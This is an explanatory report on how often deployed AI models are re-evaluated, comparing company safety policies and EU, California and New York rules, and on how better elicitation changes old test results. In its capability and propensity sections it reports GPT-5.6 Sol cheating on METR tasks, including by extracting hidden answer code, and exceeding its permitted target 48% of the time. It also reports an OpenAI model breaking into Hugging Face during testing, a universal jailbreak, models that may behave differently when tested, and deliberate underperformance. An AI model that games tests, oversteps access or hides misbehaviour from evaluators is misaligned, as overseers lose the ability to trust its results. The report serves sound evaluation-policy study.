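# How often to re-evaluate deployed AI models, and what evidence justifies waiting longer

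## What an evaluation result covers and why it goes out of date

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, sometimes with outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and use the results to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of one system and expresses doubt that the science is mature enough to certify anything as safe.

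Re-evaluation means testing a model again after release to see whether the earlier judgement of its risk still holds. When to re-evaluate depends on what the first test covered, which is usually only part of what the model's name refers to.

### From weights to deployed system

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model version is one set of weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produces a new version.

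People use a deployed system, which consists of the weights plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything), filters that block some inputs and outputs, and a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps). Terminology varies, however, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, counts the same weights with different tools as different versions.

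Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, has many parts. One model handles the spoken conversation, another does the reasoning and calls the tools, and the firm's own software coordinates the two. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed Zara from March to August 2026 through 2,611 interviews that human reviewers had scored. micro1 would have learned little about how the interviews went from a benchmark score for either model.

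*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates four things that people often use one score to represent: the model's answers on the benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of using that work. Good evidence about one of these isn't automatically good evidence about the next. In Reynolds's example, vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

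### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Developers mostly use it to support a negative claim, such as that the model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A single failed attempt is poor evidence for such a claim because the prompt may have been bad. Testers therefore try to draw out the most the model can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning, which is called elicitation. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The distance between the measured ability and the threshold is the safety margin.

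The measurement itself can be unreliable. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

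Propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A propensity evaluation estimates how often a model does something under the test conditions. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they were allowed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

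That zero is reassuring about those tasks but less so about real use, because a model that recognizes it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt and that OpenAI caught it. METR could be more worried by a future model with a much cleaner record, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

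Safeguard evaluations test whether filters, refusals and other protections withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. They support the claim that a model with a dangerous ability is hard to misuse. In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and, with six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets users past the protections in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's finding therefore applies to a different configuration from the one released to the public.

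The kind of evidence that matters most depends on the model. If its abilities are far below the threshold, the case for release barely relies on safeguards, but above the threshold the case relies entirely on them, so one new jailbreak can invalidate it.

### Four ways a result ages

The most obvious reason an evaluation result goes out of date is that the model's weights change. On 16 July 2026, micro1 moved its interviewer, Zara, to the next version of its real-time voice model, so scores from June described Zara running on the earlier version.

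The system around a model can change while the model's weights stay the same. Two weeks later, micro1 gave Zara a reconnect timeout and a question tracker, neither of which changes the model. AISI lists more significant changes, such as adding web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), or an interface that lets customers fine-tune the model themselves.

Testers and attackers also get better at elicitation, so a result can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Once AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a claim that none was known would no longer have been true. Capability results go out of date in the same way, but more slowly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that better prompting or tools may give a model abilities months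 after launch that it didn't show at launch. The report therefore suggests either leaving a margin for such gains or treating results as valid for a limited time.

Finally, users and tasks change. Software and engineering roles made up 17% of Zara's interviews in March and 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but 44% of applicants to jobs posted in August. The old scores came from a different group of candidates, and Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the new candidates' calls went wrong more often. Some uses also emerge only after release, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example.

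An evaluation result can go out of date even if nobody alters the model's weights. The European Commission's chapter gives examples of what can undermine a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable. They include further training, but also new tools, more computation at the time of use, new integrations, serious incidents or near misses with a similar model, and better evaluation methods. A company could therefore have to reopen its case even if it hasn't changed the model for a year.

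Zara provides one of the few measurements of how fast an evaluation result goes out of date. Its reliability changed materially even between the firm's logged deployments. From the size of those unexplained changes, Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about Zara's current reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they saw across a deployment. They call the estimate imprecise because a few sudden shifts account for most of the unexplained change. They also could not rule out that the vendor had altered a model while keeping its name, so some of the drift may have come from changed weights. The estimate covers only interview quality in one product, and results on a model's knowledge of pathogens may go out of date at a quite different rate.

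Evaluation scores can also change because the grader has changed. Two people reviewing the same batches of Zara's interviews gave scores that differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Raw scores went flat when the stricter reviewer joined in May, but after adjusting for who was scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability was rising by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. They warn that a new version of an AI judge is likewise a new reviewer. Anyone comparing this year's result with last year's needs both years' graders to score some of the same material.

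### Light checks and full assessments

A light check is a quick, mostly automated set of tests that a developer uses to decide whether a full assessment is needed. A full assessment is a complete evaluation of a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards that ends in a decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

AISI set out a tiered approach of this sort in 2024. The first tier is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, testers move on to manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or try to get harmful help from it. This takes another one to two weeks. The top tier is for large jumps in capability or worrying findings in the lower tiers. It takes several weeks and can include studies that compare people working with and without the model.

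Developers interpret a light check mostly by comparing the new version's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe enough. If both models are far below the threshold, a modest gain may not matter, because even a large measurement error would leave the new version well short of it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that close to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect meaningful progress towards the dangerous ability. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test setup may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

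The main weakness of a light check is that it can miss what a full assessment would find, and a false negative does not justify waiting longer to re-evaluate. AISI left open how far the result of a lighter evaluation can substitute for that of a fuller one.

### What a full assessment costs

The European Commission's chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Testers should have both technical skill and knowledge of the relevant field, and the chapter's example qualifications include a doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. Testers also need enough computing power for repeat runs, engineers who can tell a software bug from a real failure, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

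Outside testers usually get less time than that. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered the published figures with AI help and some spot checks. These are from 2025 and 2026:

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
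| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these reaches 20 business days. Many other releases had outside testing of undisclosed length, so the releases in the table may not be typical. One tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop.

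Testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They usually lack the time to design new methods, build custom scaffolding or rerun failed tests. A longer window takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the size of the change. Query access might be enough for a minor update, while a step change in capability might justify access to the model's internals.

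Access also comes with conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR reported no changes to its conclusions, but cautioned the public against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

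### Why not test everything all the time?

Automated tests take few resources, so there is little reason not to run them often. Full assessments are harder to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum considers the most realistic human studies too demanding to repeat for every model, and thinks they may not be informative even if repeated. Under the definition in *R-BED* (2026), continuous assurance does not require continuously rerunning every test, and the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply can be kept.

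In Zhang and Esposito's model, nonstop testing is the best policy only if tests cost nothing or the system drifts infinitely fast. A test also has no value if nobody can change anything in response to its findings. Frequent small tests are also noisy. The rate of critical failures in Zara's batches ranged from zero to 11.1%, with sampling errors of one to two percentage points, so a firm that reacted to every batch would sometimes be reacting to random variation.

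Testers can instead design an evaluation to cover a set period ahead. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, and asked whether those would be dangerous.

The interval is the longest time allowed between two full assessments if nothing triggers one earlier. A trigger is a change or event that should prompt re-evaluation even if the interval hasn't ended, such as a new tool, a serious incident, or a jump in effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and it serves as a rough measure of capability. Developers can write down some triggers in advance as expiry conditions. If one of these conditions is met, an earlier judgement of safety is no longer valid.

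Triggers work for changes that somebody makes or notices. micro1 knew the dates of its three deployments and could have tested on each of them. It would not have known when a vendor made an unannounced update under the same model name, or when the mix of candidates had shifted too far. Scheduled evaluations are meant to catch changes like these. But a schedule doesn't help with a major change the day after a full assessment if the developer waits the whole interval before testing again.

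A developer who wants to wait longer between evaluations needs reasons to think that little has changed unnoticed. These can come from monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing evidence from the model's real use after release. They can also come from interpretability evidence, which draws on the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Adding sources helps less when they would all miss the same kind of failure.

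*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also points out that evidence goes out of date at different rates in different systems. A single interval for every model would therefore be too long for some and shorter than necessary for others. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) address when or how often to evaluate.

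## Intervals and triggers in company policies and law

Companies wrote most of the rules on re-evaluation themselves. According to METR, sixteen AI developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. The EU, California and New York have added legal duties for the largest developers.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each originally planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown by a fixed multiple, which was four at Anthropic, six at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. All three have since dropped the multiple and rely largely on their own judgement of whether a model has changed enough to matter. Of the three, only Anthropic has kept a deadline in months.

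### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Testers were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer below each capability threshold. This was wider than the fourfold gap between tests, so a model that passed one test should still have been below the threshold at the next.

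In an October 2024 entry in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year. Its latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company also says in the changelog that the quarterly deadline had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

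In the same log entry, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, including letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, and asking it to reason step by step. This is better evidence for doubling the interval than a three-day overrun, which is a weak reason. A test without these techniques can give a falsely low score, which the company then relies on until the next round. Anthropic thought the risk of serious under-elicitation was low.

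Even so, its argument for six months is based on how long good testing takes, not on how quickly the results go out of date. Anthropic could also have kept light checks every quarter and run full assessments every six months.

At the same time, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling and research would affect the model's capabilities. It acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

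### How the six-month rule worked

The rule is easiest to follow in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Staff began with a preliminary assessment, which was a light check on new models and, where needed, existing ones. They moved on to a full assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

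- On automated tests in risky domains, the model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Anthropic defined effective compute by performance, so training logs alone could not show whether the fourfold condition had been met. An increase of K meant that the model performed as well as if the company had trained the baseline model with K times the computation. Checking the condition therefore required testing the model, and a light check with poor elicitation could miss a fourfold increase.

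The six-month condition didn't have this weakness. Anthropic counted it in calendar time because it couldn't measure the effect of post-training improvements more precisely. For a deployed model with fixed weights, this condition mattered most, because prompting and scaffolds keep improving.

Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model meeting either condition. Testers had to forecast informally how much the scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. At least once a year, executives had to re-approve the safeguards for models above a threshold.

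### Risk Reports and what they leave open

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. It has no compute multiple, and a new release does not by itself require a new Risk Report. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including at least any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

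Anthropic's policy calls for a separate analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analysed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so a slow internal decision also delays publication. The policy gives no figure for how large a difference counts as significant.

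For each model in a Risk Report, Anthropic commits to documenting its evaluations, their results and any other evidence it considered, but it doesn't commit to running new evaluations for the report. It can also analyse similar models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases part of its case against severe hidden misalignment on experience with the company's earlier models. That may be reasonable evidence, but a reader who wants to know how old the results are has to check the date of each test as well as the date of the report.

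The first Risk Report came out in February 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the second appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic therefore used most of the six months allowed between reports, and its coverage date was the earliest that the 30-day rule allows. If the third report arrives at the six-month limit, in mid-February 2027, the second will by then describe the company as it was seven months earlier. Any analysis of a single model published between the two reports would partly fill that gap.

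In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy, Williams and Freund welcome the reports, partly because they cover internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. METR has reviewed parts of these reports, but the policy requires outside review only in two narrow cases: when a report on a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, which would catch a late report but not a poorly done one.

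### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under version 3.1, the company instead assesses a new frontier model on first release, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

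Google DeepMind's tests have alert thresholds, which are scores set below the dangerous level of ability. A model that reaches one might reach the dangerous level before the company next runs the tests, so the alert gives the company time to prepare safeguards or examine the model more closely.

Deciding how far below the dangerous level to set the alert threshold is difficult because it depends on how much a model could improve before the next assessment, and therefore on when that assessment will happen. The 2024 plan indicated roughly when it would be, but a rule that requires reassessment only after a material change sets no date. The company can compensate by lowering the threshold, but it then has to guess how long the gap between assessments will be.

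### OpenAI's rules, old and new

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. That covers every frontier model the company plans to release and significant changes in how it offers an existing one, such as releasing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. A minor update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

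Someone has to run a test to notice an unexpected gain. OpenAI relies on evaluations that take few resources to repeat, along with "periodic deeper dives" to confirm that those evaluations still work. It does not say how often it will do the deeper dives.

The company's reason is that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often. This also helps explain why a compute multiple is a less useful trigger than it was in 2023. If a model can gain new abilities from relatively little extra training, a trigger set at a doubling of training compute will miss some of those gains.

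OpenAI is now replacing these rules. In August 2026 the company said that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two recent developments as signs of growing risk. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

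The existing framework was still in use on 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied it and concluded, after further evaluations, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews depend on a model's progress through development, so they do little to help decide when to re-test one that has been on the market for a year.

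OpenAI's legal duties would remain even if it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets those duties, and uses legal compute thresholds that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on.

### Microsoft, Naver and Amazon

METR's December 2025 comparison includes three simpler rules. Microsoft commits to a light check of the models its policy covers at least every six months, to see what capabilities fine-tuning and new tools have added. If the check finds frontier-level capabilities, Microsoft does a deeper assessment.

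Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Amazon re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities. Under this rule alone, Amazon would never re-evaluate a model it did not update, however much attackers learned about it.

Some policies in METR's comparison have changed since it was published, so anyone relying on one of these rules should check the company's current policy.

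### The EU's six-month rule and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter describes one way to meet those duties. A company that signs up sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining, among other things, why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter, companies are expected to run light checks at trigger points between full assessments. Companies define these points, including how far apart they are, and can base them on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or the tools available to the model. Depending on the results of the checks, and on findings from monitoring and incidents, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, if necessary by doing a full one.

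Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case. Four of the chapter's five example grounds are an actual or imminent material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do); a material change in how people use or integrate it; a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one; and better evaluation methods or new doubts about the old results. The fifth is that a condition the company set for its case to expire has been met.

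If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market. On other grounds, it has a "reasonable" time to do both after becoming aware of those grounds.

There is also a calendar rule. A company must update the Model Report at least every six months for a model that is among its most capable on the market. Older and weaker models fall outside this rule, although the five grounds still apply to them. Even for the most capable models, a company can skip the update in any of these cases:

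- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The exemption for unchanged models matters most for a deployed model that nobody is updating. Its users may have changed, and testers may have found better ways to draw out its abilities, but neither is clearly a change in the model's own capabilities. Both are among the five grounds, but those depend on the company noticing them. The six-month deadline therefore may not apply to such a model, leaving only the triggers.

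### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a company rely on an assessment of another model. The company first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have completed the full process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and protections, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

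It then compares the two models, one risk at a time. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

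This is a sensible way to avoid repeating weeks of work for a smaller or weaker version of a model that has already had a full assessment. But the test has two weaknesses. It relies on light benchmarks to rule out an increase in risk, and these can miss a real increase. Also, a reference model that qualifies because it was on the market before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment under the code.

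A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after a serious incident. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped. This can affect every model that relied on the comparison, so a company using the exemption needs a record of which models those are.

METR (2025) offers a template for companies writing their own rules under the code. The template has separate headings for timing and for similarly safe or safer models. METR notes that it does not necessarily reflect its view of an ideal framework.

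### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no interval for re-testing a deployed model. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The company decides whether a modification is substantial and explains how in its published framework, which it must review at least once a year.

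The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This requirement doesn't make them repeat any assessments. Williams and Freund consider the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the state expects in these summaries.

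Anthropic proposed a similar trigger for a federal law. Under the proposal, described in Anthropic's account of how it complies with SB 53, developers would publish documentation of their testing when they deploy a model and update it if they substantially modify the model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, largely follows California's law. It too relies on a published framework that the company reviews every year. The clearest difference in timing is that companies must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. Neither deadline requires a company to re-evaluate its model, but an incident report gives regulators a reason to ask when the company last tested it.

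| Policy or law | Longest interval | What calls for action sooner | What excuses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Six months of accumulated elicitation improvements | Fourfold effective compute, or the officer's decision | Model below both limits |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Six months between Risk Reports | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a significantly riskier internal model (30 days) | Existing test results can be reused |
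| Google DeepMind, 2024 (replaced) | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold effective compute | The schedule was only an aim |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | None | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No such change |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None, though deeper tests are "periodic" | New frontier model, significant change in deployment, or unexpected gain | Earlier assessment still applies |
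| Microsoft | Six months between light checks | Signs of frontier capability lead to a deeper assessment | No full assessment if the light check finds none |
| Naver | Three months | Sixfold increase in performance | The schedule is a goal |
| Amazon | None | Major update that could enhance capabilities | No such update |
| EU code of practice | Six months, for a company's most capable models | Anything that materially undermines the safety case | Unchanged model, stronger model due within a month, or "similarly safe or safer" |
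| California, SB 53 | None for repeat tests | New or substantially modified model | Company defines "substantially modified" |
| New York, RAISE Act | None for repeat tests | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

### Should the calendar or the change decide?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of company policies, criticises rules that make how often a company evaluates its models depend on whether it has noticed a jump in capability. The concern is that this reasoning is circular, because a company that hasn't tested a model recently may see no sign of a jump and conclude that it needn't test.

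In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A company that decides whether to re-evaluate a model by estimating how much it has changed can similarly underestimate the change.

Some failures have nothing to do with a jump in capability. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin notes that the company downgraded its February verdict. A trigger based on capability gains would not have drawn attention to this gap. But the February report was on schedule and its verdict still needed correcting, so scheduled reviews help only if reviewers check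 that the safeguards are running.

Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Companies have a similar but weaker incentive not to call a change "significant" or "material", because that would require weeks of testing. A fixed date leaves less room for interpretation, although Anthropic found some ambiguity even in its three-month interval.

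There are also serious arguments for change-based rules. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that a tight schedule can lower the quality of the tests, and a full assessment of a model that has barely changed takes up time that experts could spend examining a new one. Change-based testing can also be quick. OpenAI took weeks to go from suspecting that Astra might reach the Critical threshold to concluding that it did, and a six-monthly schedule would have added nothing. But Astra was about to be released and had the company's full attention, which an older model with a steady customer base is less likely to get.

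A fixed interval can also become too long if AI progress speeds up. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign of Critical ability in self-improvement is progress equal to a model generation in about four weeks, sustained for several months. At that speed, a six-month interval would span about six generations, and a company that relied only on the calendar would be assessing models it had replaced months earlier.

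These are good reasons to test early when something changes, but weaker reasons to have no deadline at all, since a company won't notice every change. Microsoft's rule is a reasonable compromise because a light check every six months takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change first. But a model can keep passing light checks without ever having another full assessment. A developer that waits because "nothing has changed" should be able to show how it looked for changes and when it last did so.

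## How much better methods and scaffolds change an old result

Better elicitation can show that an old result was too low, even if the model's weights haven't changed. The size of the error seems to depend more on how hard the first testers tried than on how many months have passed.

### Getting more out of the same weights

Prompting takes the least effort. A tester might show the model a few solved examples or ask it to reason step by step. Tools help with tasks the model does badly alone, such as exact calculation or looking up recent facts. A multi-agent scaffold splits the work among several copies of the model, so one copy might write the plan while others carry it out and check the results.

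Testers can also let the model use more computation, which they usually count in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The extra tokens can go into one long attempt, which gives the model time to find and fix its mistakes, or into many separate attempts, one of which may succeed. In a long attempt, the context window eventually fills up, so scaffolds often use compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its work with a summary and continues.

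Some testers also fine-tune the model, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This produces a new version, but it counts as elicitation if the aim is to learn what someone could get from the original model with a little extra training. Fine-tuning that developers and customers do to change a product is not elicitation.

### Estimates from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many of these methods using a measure they call the compute-equivalent gain. They took a model's benchmark score with a method and estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. They then divided this estimate by the compute used to train the original model. A gain of 5 means the method helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute.

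| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 |
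| Agent scaffold | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the methods studied improved scores on the benchmark in question by more than a fivefold increase in training would, which exceeds Anthropic's old fourfold trigger for re-evaluation. But these gains are often narrower than those from more training, which tends to make a model better at most things. Learning to use a browser, for example, makes a model better at looking things up.

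Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published scores and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a minimum gain, and they say they don't have high confidence in any single figure. The estimates are also old, and developers now train models before release to reason step by step and use tools, so a tester can't count on getting those gains again.

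The compute figures are probably the more lasting result. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, which means many people besides the developer could afford it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

### Why one test gives only a lower bound

In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may simply have run out of tokens or lacked a tool that an attacker would have given it.

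Only genuine successes should count, because treating cheating as success can make a score far too high, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

A developer may know that a result is a lower bound without knowing how far the model's real ability exceeds it. OpenAI allows for this with safety margins, and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also records expiry conditions, which could sensibly include a large gain from a new elicitation method. METR found commitments on capability elicitation in only seven of the twelve company policies it compared.

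### Larger token budgets

The clearest recent gains without changing a model's weights come from letting models work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company, giving older and newer models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, extra tokens had rarely made much difference, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failure. In these tests, the older models gained less from the extra tokens than the newer ones did.

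AISI later expressed the effect as a change in time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given probability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the best current models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

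With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. A rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is about 2.6 doublings, so the larger budget raised the horizon about as much as a year of new releases would. Testing the model with 50 million tokens from the start would have found the higher figure and left much less reason to worry about what a later retest would show.

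The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

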